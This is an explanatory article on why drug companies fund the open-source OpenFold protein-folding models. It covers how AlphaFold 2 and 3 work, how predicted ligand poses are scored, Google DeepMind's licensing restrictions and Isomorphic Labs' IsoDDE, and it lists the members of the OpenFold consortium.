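# Why drug companies pay for open-source protein-folding models

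## What was reported in January 2026, and what do protein-folding models do?

A protein-folding model is an AI model that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chain of amino acids. The best known are the AlphaFold models from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Drug companies are interested in these models because most drugs work by attaching to a protein. Some of these companies, which guard their own research data closely, help pay for OpenFold, a separate series of models that anyone, including competitors, can download and use.

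In *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* (January 2026), Kai Williams, a reporter at the newsletter Understanding AI, wrote that drug companies need AI tools they can't easily build themselves, and that "they really did not want to be dependent on Google", which bars outsiders from using its AlphaFold 3 model commercially. Companies that support OpenFold get early access to its models and a say in its research, and in return they put up with everyone else getting the models too.

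Most of Williams's named sources work on OpenFold. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a professor at Columbia University, co-founded the project in 2021. Lukas Jarosch is a PhD student working on its newest model, Jennifer Wei is a software engineer who used to work at Google, and Mallory Tollefson is the project's business development manager. Claus Wilke, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave an outside view. Williams quotes nobody from a drug company, so the account of what the companies want comes from the people they fund and from Williams's reading of the incentives. It may well be right, but it needs checking against what the companies have said and done. Checking it requires some knowledge of what the models predict and which parts of a model its makers can give away.

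### Proteins, pockets and crystals

Proteins carry out many of the functions of a living body. For example, insulin regulates blood sugar and antibodies fight infection. Each protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 types. The chain folds into a particular shape, and what the protein can do depends on that shape.

Williams's example is myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Its chain folds to form a small pocket that holds a molecule containing an iron atom. The pocket's shape lets the iron pick up oxygen and release it when the muscle needs it. A molecule that binds to a protein, as this one does, is called a ligand, though in drug research the word usually means a small drug-like molecule. Nearly all drugs also bind to proteins (Harvard Medicine, 2024), often by fitting into a pocket and so switching the protein on or off. A chemist who can see the pocket therefore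 has some idea of which molecules might fit it.

A protein's shape is hard to see. The usual method is X-ray crystallography, in which researchers crystallise many copies of the protein, fire X-rays at the crystal and work out the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. Some proteins are hard to crystallise. When John Kendrew set out to model myoglobin in the mid-20th century, he tried penguin, tortoise and porpoise meat before whale meat gave crystals of a useful size. Techniques have improved considerably since then, but a difficult protein can still take months or years, and the newer alternatives to crystallography are also expensive.

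Finding the order of the amino acids, by contrast, is "very easy", Wilke told Williams. So biologists have far more sequences than structures. Researchers deposit the structures they measure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB), which holds about 200,000, many of them repeats or variants. When DeepMind described AlphaFold 2 in 2021, biologists had structures for around 100,000 distinct proteins and sequences for billions. Even for human proteins, which have had more attention than most, measured structures covered only 17% of the amino acids, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

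### How related proteins give away a shape

A protein's sequence should in principle be enough to work out its shape, but a chain can fold in so many ways that trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe. Researchers have long looked for shortcuts, and the most productive one uses evidence from evolution.

Most proteins have relatives: versions of the same protein in other species, or cousins within one species, whose sequences have drifted apart over time. A multiple sequence alignment (MSA) is a grid with one protein in each row and matching positions in the same column. Here is an invented one, far smaller than any real case, in which each letter stands for a type of amino acid:

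| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein of interest | M | K | L | G | E | A |
| Relative A | M | E | L | G | K | A |
| Relative B | M | K | V | G | E | S |
| Relative C | M | E | V | G | K | A |

Positions 2 and 5 change together. Whenever one has K (lysine), which carries a positive charge, the other has E (glutamate), which carries a negative one. This is probably because the two positions touch in the folded protein, where their opposite charges hold them together. A mutation that flips one charge weakens the protein, and a second mutation that flips the other repairs it. Biologists call this coevolution. Each such pair suggests that two positions far apart on the chain are close together in the folded protein, and with enough pairs it is possible to work out the fold.

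Four rows prove nothing, since two columns can easily match by accident. More relatives help, up to a point. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) found that AlphaFold 2's accuracy fell substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, while going beyond 100 brought only small gains. The researchers suspect that the model needs the alignment to find the rough fold but can refine the details without it.

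### What AlphaFold 2 predicts

Coevolution was an established idea before DeepMind took it up, but AlphaFold 2, announced in 2020, made far better use of it. The model takes in the protein's sequence, an MSA of its relatives and, where the PDB has any, a few measured structures of similar proteins. The first part of the network works on two tables. One is the alignment, and the other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein, which gradually comes to describe how the two are positioned relative to each other. Information passes between the tables through 48 successive blocks. The network also adjusts the pairs in triangles, because distances have to be consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.

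The second part turns the pair table into a shape. It starts with every amino acid at the same point in space, then shifts and rotates each one until they form a folded chain. The result goes back into the network for further rounds of correction. Along with the coordinates, the network outputs a confidence score for each amino acid, which correlates fairly well with the actual accuracy.

AlphaFold 2 became famous through CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest held every two years in which entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet made public. Jumper and colleagues report a median error of 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) along the protein's backbone, against 2.8 for the next best entrant. AlphaFold 2's typical error was therefore less than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 ångströms.

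AlphaFold 2 predicts the positions of protein atoms only. At first it handled only single chains, but DeepMind later trained a version for several proteins together. For one CASP14 protein that binds a zinc atom, the model placed the surrounding amino acids correctly and left a gap where the zinc should be. Jumper and colleagues also found that it could predict proteins that fold only around a haem group, an iron-containing molecule found in myoglobin. The model was trained on PDB structures, where such pockets are usually full, so it tends to reproduce the shape of a full pocket. This works when the sequence indicates what belongs in the pocket, but the sequence can't indicate a new drug, because no protein evolved to bind it.

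### What AlphaFold 3 added

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind developed with Alphabet's drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, is a co-folding model, which means it predicts the joint shape of a protein and whatever binds to it. The user enters the sequences of the protein and any other proteins, DNA or RNA, and describes a ligand by its chemical formula written as a line of text. The model returns the positions of the atoms in the assembly. The ligand's position and orientation in its pocket are called its pose.

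To do this, the developers had to give up much of AlphaFold 2's design, because it relied on the standard geometry of amino acids and a drug can have almost any arrangement of atoms. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a replacement based on diffusion, the method behind many image generators. The developers randomly displace the atoms in known structures and train the network to recover the true positions. To make a prediction, the trained model starts from random atom positions and corrects them step by step. Different starting positions give different predictions, so users usually generate 25 and keep the one with the best confidence score.

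The alignment also plays a smaller part than before. It still helps with the protein, but a synthetic drug has no evolutionary relatives, so the alignment can't show coevolution between the drug and the pocket. The model has to learn how ligands bind from examples in the PDB, where suitable ones are scarce. Only about 2% of the public structures used to train AlphaFold 3 and its OpenFold counterpart pair a protein with a drug-like molecule, Robin Röhm said in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. Röhm runs Apheris, a Berlin company that helps drug makers train models on their private structures, so he has a commercial interest in the claim.

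For a drug company, the most important step is from predicting a protein alone to predicting it with a ligand. Chemists have had docking programs to predict poses for decades, but these need a protein structure that is already known. AlphaFold 3 needs only the protein's sequence and the ligand's formula. Abramson and colleagues tested a version trained only on older data on PoseBusters, a set of 428 measured protein–ligand structures. It clearly beat the docking program Vina, even though Vina started with the protein's measured structure from each test case, which nobody has in a real project.

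Replying to a reader on Understanding AI's site, a writer who appears to be Williams described how drug companies hope to use the models. A company looking for a drug that targets a particular receptor could run many candidates through the model, then make and test only the promising ones. The writer also acknowledged real doubt about whether the models are good enough for this yet. That is hard for outsiders to judge because drug companies seldom publish their internal tests.

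### Two ways to score a prediction

Most published tests of co-folding models use one or both of two measures. The first is ligand RMSD, the root-mean-square distance between the predicted and the measured atoms of the ligand. Since a prediction comes with no fixed place in space, the scorer first lays the predicted pocket over the measured one as closely as possible. Then, for each of the ligand's *n* atoms (leaving out hydrogen), the scorer measures the distance *d* between where the model put the atom and where it really is:

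RMSD = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n]

If a model misplaces the three atoms of a ligand by 1, 1 and 2 ångströms, the squared errors are 1, 1 and 4, which average 2. The RMSD is the square root of that, about 1.41 ångströms. By the usual convention, a pose within 2 ångströms is correct, so this one passes. If the third atom is off by 3.5 ångströms instead, the squared errors average 4.75 and the RMSD is 2.18 ångströms. The pose fails, although the plain average of the three errors is only 1.83 ångströms. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones, which suits the purpose because a ligand with one end pointing the wrong way can mislead a chemist badly.

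Under the 2-ångström convention, a pose that is off by 1.9 ångströms counts as a success and one that is off by 2.1 counts as a failure, though a chemist would hardly see the difference. Scorers also differ in which parts of the protein they align. Abramson and colleagues align the backbone atoms within 10 ångströms of the ligand. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, which covers a later contest, aligns only the amino acids that come within 4 ångströms of the ligand. Success rates from two benchmarks are therefore not strictly comparable, even when both use the 2-ångström cutoff.

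A prediction can have a low RMSD and still contain a chemical mistake. Many molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and the body may respond differently to each. In one PoseBusters case, the input was the beta form of a sugar acid, but AlphaFold 3 produced the alpha form, which differs in the handedness of a single atom. Handedness errors occurred in 4.4% of the benchmark.

The second measure, interface lDDT, compares distances within each structure, so the predicted and measured structures don't need to be aligned. *ORIGAMI*, a July 2026 paper on scoring protein complexes, describes the calculation for two proteins. The scorer lists every pair of atoms, one from each protein, that lie within a set radius of each other in the measured structure (15 ångströms in that paper). For a drug bound to a protein, one atom in each pair comes from the ligand. The scorer then calculates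 the share of pairs whose predicted distance is within 0.5 ångströms of the measured distance, and does the same for limits of 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. The score is the average of those four shares.

Three pairs are enough to show it:

| Pair | Measured distance (Å) | Predicted distance (Å) | Difference (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Second | 4.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Third | 6.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |

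A third of the pairs pass at 0.5 ångströms, a third at 1, two-thirds at 2, and all of them at 4. The average of these four fractions is 0.58, and a perfect prediction scores 1. Interface lDDT gives partial credit to predictions that get none under the 2-ångström rule. Errors don't lower the score any further once they pass 4 ångströms, so a single misplaced atom distorts it less than it distorts an RMSD.

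### What a correct pose leaves out

If a model predicts the pose correctly, the chemist knows which parts of the ligand touch which parts of the protein, where there is room to add a group of atoms, and where an addition would hit the wall of the pocket. This helps the chemist improve a molecule that is already known to bind.

A pose does not tell the chemist how tightly the ligand binds, known as its binding affinity. Chemists often express affinity as the concentration of ligand at which half the protein molecules are occupied, so a lower figure means tighter binding. Two ligands can sit in a pocket in almost the same pose and differ a hundredfold in affinity. Affinity depends on the difference in energy between the bound and unbound states, and a pose shows only the bound state. It leaves out the water that the ligand pushes from the pocket and the energy required for the protein to change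 shape.

AlphaFold 3 has particular trouble with changes of shape. The protein cereblon is open when empty and closed when certain drugs bind to it, but Abramson and colleagues report that the model predicts the closed form in both cases. Nobody could work out from those two predictions how much energy it takes for the protein to close. Woody Sherman, a drug-company scientist who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, told Science News that proteins in cells vibrate and move, surrounded by water and ions, and that static images capture none of this.

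A more basic problem for screening is that a co-folding model produces a pose for any ligand the user enters, even one that would never bind to the protein. The confidence score gives some warning, but it estimates how accurate the pose is, not affinity, which is how strongly the ligand binds. The CASP16 organisers therefore invited predictions of pose and affinity as separate tasks. A good result on one is weak evidence about the other, and the kind of screening described in the reply on Understanding AI's site depends heavily on affinity.

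### The parts of a model that can be open

People mean different things when they call a model "open." Four parts of a model matter here, and a developer can release any of them without the others.

| Part | What it is | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code | The program that runs the finished model | Make predictions, given the weights |
| Weights | The learned numbers that make the model work | Make predictions, given the code |
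| Training code | The program that adjusts the weights to fit data | Train the model further on new structures, or train a new one |
| Training data | Structures, alignments and any artificial examples | Rebuild the model, or check what it had already seen before a test |

*Open source protein models*, by scalingbiotech, recounts that AlphaFold 2 was released with its weights and inference code but without its training code. Outsiders could make as many predictions as they liked, but they could not readily train the model on their own structures. In TACC's *AI, Computation, and the Folds of Life* (2024), Nazim Bouatta, another founder of OpenFold, named this as the gap OpenFold filled. Being able to train the model matters a great deal to a company with a private archive of protein structures.

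Training data can be hard to obtain even when its sources are public. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on public databases but did not release the alignments it had computed from them. According to Williams, recomputing them costs so much that many groups settled for adjusting DeepMind's finished model.

From here on, an open-source model means one whose code and weights are licensed for commercial use. A fully open model also comes with its training code and training data. Each part can have its own licence, so the licences need as much attention as the files. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), a November study of whether AlphaFold 3 gives the same answers on different computer chips, shows how much the terms can differ. The researchers put their own code and input files online under licences that permit commercial use, but they could not include the weights, which only Google DeepMind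 distributes. They also put AlphaFold 3's predicted structures online, but Google's terms restrict those to non-commercial use.

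## What has Google kept back from outside users?

Google has shared less with each generation of its protein-folding technology. Drug companies can use AlphaFold 2 freely but not AlphaFold 3, which academics can use if Google approves their request. The newest system, IsoDDE, belongs to Isomorphic Labs, which uses it for its own drug projects and those of its partners.

| What outsiders can get | AlphaFold 2 (2021) | AlphaFold 3 (2024) | IsoDDE (2026) |
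|---|---|---|---|
| Account of the method | Detailed paper | Detailed paper with pseudocode | Report of results, with little on method |
| Inference code | Yes | Yes, since November 2024 | No |
| Weights | Yes | On request, for non-commercial use | No |
| Training code | No | No | No |
| Commercial use | Yes, after a change of licence | Code only, without the weights | Only through a deal with Isomorphic |

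### AlphaFold 2 and its licence

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in July 2021. The code came under the Apache License 2.0, an open-source licence that allows commercial use (*alphafold LICENSE*, 2021). The trained model's weights had separate terms that at first ruled out commercial use, so a drug company could use the code but not the weights. DeepMind later moved the weights to a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone, including companies, use them if they credit the source.

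One reason for creating OpenFold was to give drug companies a model they could legally use. According to Understanding AI, this goal became irrelevant once DeepMind loosened the licence. DeepMind still had not released the training code or the alignments, so Endpoints News goes a little too far in calling AlphaFold 2 "fully open-sourced".

Most users could still do what they wanted with AlphaFold 2. Roland Dunbrack, a professor at Fox Chase Cancer Center, said in GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* that outsiders had used the code to build easier-to-use servers, tools for predicting structures in bulk, and methods for particular kinds of protein. A drug company could run the model on its own computers as often as it liked, without telling Google which proteins it was working on. But the licence covered only AlphaFold 2, and nobody outside Google could know what terms the next model would have.

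OpenFold announced its first drug-company funding in June 2022, almost two years before AlphaFold 3 came out, so AlphaFold 3's terms can't be why those companies started paying. They may be why some stayed or others joined later.

### A paper without a program

Nature published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 without the model's code or weights. DeepMind supplied pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms that computers can't run. Outsiders could use the model only through AlphaFold Server, a Google website that allowed ten predictions a day for non-commercial work. The server accepted ligands only from a fixed list, so users could not enter a new drug-like molecule. Outsiders therefore could not test the claim that mattered most to drug companies, that the model could predict how such molecules bind to proteins.

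Dunbrack had reviewed the paper for Nature. He asked for the code repeatedly and never got it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). He also told the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake. Nature then published the revised paper without giving him a chance to review it, GEN reported.

Within days, Dunbrack, Wankowicz, Beltrao and seven other scientists wrote an open letter to the journal, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They complained that a reviewer had been unable to check the work and that the server was too limited for anyone else to do so. Turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and even then nobody could be sure that it matched the original. They accepted that companies have a right to profit from their inventions, but objected that Nature had published as a scientific paper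 something that disclosed no more than a company announcement.

More than 650 people had signed by 16 May, and more than 1,000 by the end of the month. Most were academics, but the list also includes people who gave their employers as GSK, Genentech, Moderna and Astex. This shows that some scientists in the drug industry shared the complaint, but they signed as individuals, so the list is not evidence of what their companies thought.

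DeepMind made some concessions. After the first 500 or so signatures, some of the paper's authors announced that they would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. DeepMind also raised the server's limit to 20 predictions a day. One reader of Retraction Watch thought the complaint was ridiculous, since a dozen students with 20 predictions each a day could run 7,000 structures a month. The new limit might be enough for a laboratory with a few proteins to check, but the server still would not accept new molecules, and companies could not use it for their business at all.

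### The reasons DeepMind gave

Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science and a co-author of the paper, told Nature, in remarks quoted by The Decoder, that DeepMind had to balance making the model accessible and useful to scientists against "not compromising Isomorphic’s ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". This is an ordinary commercial reason. Isomorphic was already using AlphaFold 3 on its own and its partners' drug projects. Google could have published nothing, just as drug companies usually keep their own structures private, and it did let academics use the server for free.

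Some people have also mentioned safety, since a model that helps to design drugs might help to design something harmful. This suggestion came mainly from Nature, whose editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal considers "the potential implications for biosecurity" among other things when it decides whether authors must share code. DeepMind's own statements don't support this explanation. Google said in *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024) that it had consulted more than 50 experts about the model's abilities and risks, but it did not give those risks as a reason for withholding the code. John Jumper, a senior author of the AlphaFold 3 paper, reportedly told the press that the consultations were reassuring because the benefits to science far outweighed the small added risk. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to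 be open source* also points out that DeepMind never explicitly cited biosecurity.

So the commercial reason is the one to go by. The terms DeepMind set six months later fit it too.

### What the terms forbid

DeepMind released the code and weights on 11 November 2024. Anyone can download the code. To get the weights, a researcher has to fill in a form with an institutional email address and the name and website of a non-commercial organisation. Google grants access "at Google’s sole discretion", usually answering within two or three working days. The form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, sets out the main conditions. Users may not:

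- use the weights or the predictions in connection with any commercial activity, including research on behalf of a company;
- use the predictions to train a similar model;
- share the weights outside their own organisation;
- use a copy of the weights that they got from anyone but Google.

Each file of weights contains an identifier that links it to the request, and Google may keep records of who downloaded what so it can investigate violations.

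The first condition stops a drug company from getting round the ban by paying a university laboratory to run the model. It also creates difficulties for academics with industrial funding. Monash University in Australia installs the code and databases on its computing cluster but makes each researcher apply for the weights separately. Its *AlphaFold 3* guide recommends legal advice for any project that has, or may have, commercial interests. The restriction also covers the predictions, which academics may publish only if they state that Google's terms still apply to anyone who uses them.

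The second condition rules out distillation, which means training a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one. DeepMind itself trained AlphaFold 3 partly on tens of millions of AlphaFold 2's most confident predictions. Outside groups are not allowed to do the same with AlphaFold 3's predictions, which could have saved them a great deal of work.

Understanding AI reports that users may not fine-tune AlphaFold 3 (train it further on new data) either. This restriction isn't among the main conditions on the request form, but DeepMind has released only the code for making predictions, so anyone who wanted to fine-tune the model would first have to write the training code.

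Google has since relaxed only the licence on the code. The request form still mentions the original non-commercial licence, but Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* code page now lists the code under Apache 2.0. Drug companies may therefore use the program but not the weights, which is about where they stood with AlphaFold 2 in July 2021. DeepMind later opened the AlphaFold 2 weights to companies, but it has not done so for AlphaFold 3, two years after its release.

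Outsiders also have not received a better model in the meantime; the improved models have gone to Isomorphic. Google DeepMind's release notes for *AlphaFold v3.0.2* list faster searches, support for newer chips and many bug fixes. According to the notes, the same weights work with every 3.0 version, and DeepMind will change the first or second part of the version number only when it releases a new model.

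### IsoDDE

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic Labs published a 27-page report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026). IsoDDE, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, predicts poses, as AlphaFold 3 does. It also predicts binding affinity and finds pockets on a protein where a drug might fit, even when no ligand for them is known. In the announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) said that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest set of poses in one benchmark, and that its drug designers use it every day.

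Isomorphic's report consists largely of results. The company did not disclose the models' design, their training data or even which models make up the engine. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, called the models "profoundly different" from other groups' models. The magazine also reported that the company has no plans to explain how they work. Michael Schaarschmidt, the company's director of machine learning, told Endpoints News that the gains came from many small improvements and some big changes to the design. He told Scientific American that the training data included public data, synthetic data and sources that the company would try to license.

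Outside scientists were often both impressed and frustrated. Mohammed AlQuraishi of OpenFold called it "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4", but added that "we know nothing of the details". He was most struck by the accuracy on molecules very different from the training data, which suggested that Isomorphic had found something new. James Fraser of the University of California, San Francisco, who had co-written the 2024 letter, told Endpoints News that the results seemed "far beyond other groups", and that the field would probably need time and some hints about the method to catch up.

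Others doubted whether anyone could judge the results. Pat Walters, a veteran of computational drug research, said that Isomorphic had not described how it separated its training data from its test data for predicting how strongly molecules bind. If the training data included some of the test cases or close relatives of them, the model could score well because it had memorized them. Ramy Farid also complained of missing detail, though Farid runs Schrödinger, which sells the physics-based software that Isomorphic says it has beaten. Outsiders could run their own tests on AlphaFold 3 once they had the weights, but they can't test IsoDDE. *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*, a post by amorehead, points out that Isomorphic offers no way to send the system a query. The post also predicts that other industrial laboratories will become bolder about withholding their software.

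Other developers also keep models private. Endpoints News lists Chai Discovery's Chai-2, Nabla Bio's JAM and Iambic's NeuralPLexer3 among recent examples. Chai Discovery had released its previous model, Chai-1, in 2024. Drug companies that worry about losing access to Google's models therefore have reason to worry about other developers' models too.

One disagreement over IsoDDE concerns the value of drug companies' data. Diego del Alamo, a computational biologist at the drug company Takeda, noted that Isomorphic had published the report after extensive efforts to form partnerships with industry and perhaps gain access to private structures. Nobody outside Isomorphic knows how much any such data contributed. Gabriele Corso, who leads Boltz, which develops a rival open-source model, doubted that private data had been essential, because Boltz was still making gains with public data. Corso has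 an obvious interest in believing this. If Corso is right, open models can catch up without the drug companies' archives; otherwise, those archives are among the most valuable things the companies could offer to Isomorphic or anyone else.

### Isomorphic's money and its partners

Isomorphic can afford to work independently. It raised $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in a round announced on 17 November 2026, a total of $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Taylor (2026) notes in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round* that the last two rounds came within six months of each other. The investment firms Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the latest round, and Alphabet invested again. Andreessen Horowitz, which also took part, has invested in Boltz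 as well.

Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson have made drug-development deals with Isomorphic, Google's drug-discovery company. According to Scientific American, the deals could be worth billions of pounds. Novartis expanded its collaboration in 2025. Johnson & Johnson is also working with an open alternative, as a member of the AISB Network, the group of drug companies that trains OpenFold's model further on private structures.

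These partners have invested in a promising technology that has not yet been shown to work in patients. *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Isomorphic had no drug in clinical trials in January 2026. In the November funding announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results and said it was moving towards trials.

### What depending on Google would involve

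If there were no good alternative to AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE, a drug company could still use AlphaFold 2 to predict a protein's shape. But it would have to make a deal with Isomorphic to get the best predictions of how a new molecule binds.

Understanding AI argues that paying a share of OpenFold's computing costs is cheaper than licensing a model from a supplier such as Isomorphic. That is plausible, but the price of a licence is hard to estimate. The article gives no figure, and Isomorphic's known deals are for developing drugs jointly, so they are a poor guide to what the predictions alone would cost. A company with no alternative supplier would also be in a weak position to bargain.

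A drug company that built its research around Google's models would also depend on terms that Google can change. So far Google has mostly changed them in users' favour, as when it opened AlphaFold 2's weights to companies and doubled the server's daily limit. But a new drug typically takes more than ten years to reach the market, and the company would have to allow for the possibility that Google makes the terms less generous in that time.

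Access to the weights also affects secrecy. Predicting a pose requires the protein's sequence and the ligand's formula, which may be the most sensitive facts in a drug project because they show which protein the company is targeting and with what molecule. A company that has the weights can run the model behind its own firewall. If the model stays on Isomorphic's computers, the company has to send both facts there. A contract can limit what Isomorphic does with them, but the company would be relying on it to protect information it otherwise wouldn't have to disclose.

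Adapting the model would be difficult too. Drug companies have hundreds of thousands of unpublished protein structures and would like a model trained on them. They can't train AlphaFold 3 on these structures because they can't have its weights. Isomorphic makes different versions of IsoDDE, including some for work with partners, and Jaderberg says these draw on different data sources. If those sources can include a partner's own structures, then IsoDDE can be adapted for that partner, but Isomorphic does the adapting and the partner has to trust it with the data.

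These restrictions matter more because Isomorphic develops its own drugs as well as selling software. It works on cancer and immune disease, as do many of its potential customers. It therefore has a reason to keep its best models for itself, or to offer them only in return for a share of the resulting drug. Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson have evidently accepted this for some of their projects. Kohli explained in 2024 that Google restricted even academics' access to AlphaFold 3 to protect Isomorphic's business. That matters to any drug company deciding whether to rely on Isomorphic more heavily, because drug companies compete directly with that business.

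## Who pays for OpenFold, and what do they get?

Drug companies, smaller biotech firms, software companies and university laboratories support OpenFold through a consortium. Members contribute money, computing time or expertise. In return they get the models early and vote on what the project works on next. Large drug companies make up only about a fifth of the member companies. How much each has given does not appear to be public.

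### Why AlQuraishi wanted a bigger organisation

Mohammed AlQuraishi was a research fellow at Harvard in 2018, when DeepMind's first AlphaFold model won the CASP contest. He wrote a blog post calling the result "a serious indictment of academic science", according to Understanding AI. DeepMind was new to the field, and academics working on protein folding outnumbered its team by about ten to one.

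AlQuraishi blamed the way universities organise research. The usual academic laboratory is a senior scientist with a handful of graduate students, and he doubted that such a group had the people or the money for a problem as big as protein folding. He thought laboratories would have to communicate more often, write better software and get far more computing power. In 2013, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton joined Google, AlQuraishi had already predicted that academic machine learning would struggle to stay relevant without more computing power.

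The Open Molecular Software Foundation, the US nonprofit that hosts OpenFold, also raised the software problem in a 2022 grant proposal, *Building open source ecosystems in molecular sciences through collaboration and technology*. It complained that academic modelling software often stops at a proof of concept, with poor documentation and nobody to maintain it.

In 2021 AlQuraishi founded OpenFold with Nazim Bouatta and Gustaf Ahdritz. They first supplied what DeepMind had left out of the AlphaFold 2 release. They wrote training code and recomputed the alignments, which took four million hours of donated computing time. They also rewrote the model in PyTorch, a more popular programming framework than Google's JAX, and Meta used parts of this version in its own protein-folding model, ESMFold. They found that the model reached 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of its training time,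 which suggests that a laboratory could test a design change without paying for a full training run.

### The companies that joined

The consortium was formed in February 2022 and announced that June, around the time the team released its first model. It said it was modelling itself on open-source consortia "such as Linux and OpenAI". Its first industry support came mostly from small companies. Besides AlQuraishi's laboratory, the founding members named in the launch announcement were Arzeda, Cyrus Biotechnology, Outpace Bio and Genentech's Prescient Design. People from the three smaller firms describe themselves as co-founders of the consortium. Genentech, which belongs to Roche, was the only large drug company among the founding members, and it was missing from OpenFold's April 2025 member list.

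Most of the large drug companies joined after AlphaFold 3 came out in May 2024. Astex and Biogen were among six new members that OpenFold announced that August. Bristol Myers Squibb and Novo Nordisk followed in April 2025, Johnson & Johnson in July 2025 and Daiichi Sankyo in June 2026. The timing fits the idea that Google's restrictions drove them to OpenFold, but AlphaFold 3 also showed how useful a co-folding model could be. OpenFold was by then building one, which would have attracted drug companies whatever Google's terms were.

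The table combines the full list that OpenFold published in April 2025 with the companies it has announced since, most recently eleven in June 2026. The table may include companies that have left, as Genentech apparently did.

| Type | Members |
|---|---|
| Large drug companies (8) | Astex, Bayer, Biogen, Bristol Myers Squibb, Daiichi Sankyo, Johnson & Johnson, Novo Nordisk, UCB |
| Biotech companies (20) | Absci, Adaptive Biotechnologies, Arzeda, Basecamp Research, CHARM Therapeutics, COGNANO, Congruence Therapeutics, Cyrus Biotechnology, Flagship Pioneering, Nxera, Outpace Bio, Pledge Therapeutics, Polaris Quantum Biotech, Psivant (now PsiThera), Puxano, Structure Therapeutics, Superluminal, Unnatural Products, Valence Labs, Visterra |
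| Software and computing companies (9) | Apheris, Benchling, Chemical Computing Group, Dassault Systèmes, Kiin Bio, Lambda, Nanome, SandboxAQ, Tamarind Bio |
| Supporting companies (3) | Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, NVIDIA |
| Academic laboratories (2) | Mohammed AlQuraishi's and Gabriel Rocklin's |

Some of these placements are debatable. OpenFold counted six global pharmaceutical companies in April 2025 without naming them, and Astex, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Otsuka, is probably the sixth. Flagship Pioneering creates and invests in biotech companies. Several firms in the biotech row mainly develop software or collect data.

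The members also want different things from OpenFold. Benchling and Tamarind Bio sell software to scientists and offer OpenFold's models through it, so a good free model makes their products more attractive. Lambda rents out the kind of computers the models run on. Bayer makes drugs, but its crop science division plans to use the newest model, OpenFold3, to study proteins from plants, weeds and pests.

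### How the consortium works

The Open Molecular Software Foundation (OMSF) employs OpenFold's staff, accepts donations on its behalf and handles the legal work. The foundation was created partly because companies found it hard to transfer smaller sums to academic groups, according to *The Open Force Field Initiative*, a paper on another of its projects. In 2022 the foundation kept 10% of each project's funding to cover its own costs.

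Each project has its own membership agreement, and most have a board that decides on research plans, hiring and spending. OpenFold has an executive committee, chaired by Woody Sherman of the biotech company PsiThera. Arzeda's chief executive, Alexandre Zanghellini, was a member in April 2025. In October 2025 OpenFold also listed Peter Clark of Novo Nordisk and Christina Taylor of Bayer Crop Science as executive members. Industry is therefore well represented among OpenFold's decision-makers, although academic and US government groups led the building of OpenFold3. These were AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia, Martin Steinegger's at Seoul National University and a programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

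According to Understanding AI, members vote on research priorities. OpenFold's announcements omit the membership fee, how long members have a model to themselves, and whether a large company's vote counts for more than a start-up's. These details would help show what the votes and early access are worth.

OMSF requires every project it hosts to release its software and data under permissive open-source licences. Member drug companies can influence what OpenFold builds, but they can't vote to keep the result for themselves while OMSF remains the host. Understanding AI suspects that they would prefer exclusive access if they could get it. Why they pay without it depends on what each company expects to gain from a model its rivals also have.

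OpenFold's work on antibodies gives some idea of how it chooses and pays for research. Many modern drugs are antibodies, but co-folding models are still poor at predicting how an antibody attaches to its target. In March 2026 OpenFold named this a major priority for the year. The same month, the Open Molecular Software Foundation announced that the consortium would pay for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to work on it in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington. OpenFold's engineers will help package and maintain the software, and anyone will be able to use the finished models. OpenFold hasn't announced whether its members voted for the project, but it would suit several of them. Absci and Visterra develop antibody drugs, and COGNANO collects antibody data from alpacas.

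### Where did the $17 million come from?

In December 2025 OpenFold's Mallory Tollefson told Understanding AI that the project had probably used about $17 million of donated compute. AlQuraishi estimated that OpenFold3's training dataset had cost about $15 million to make.

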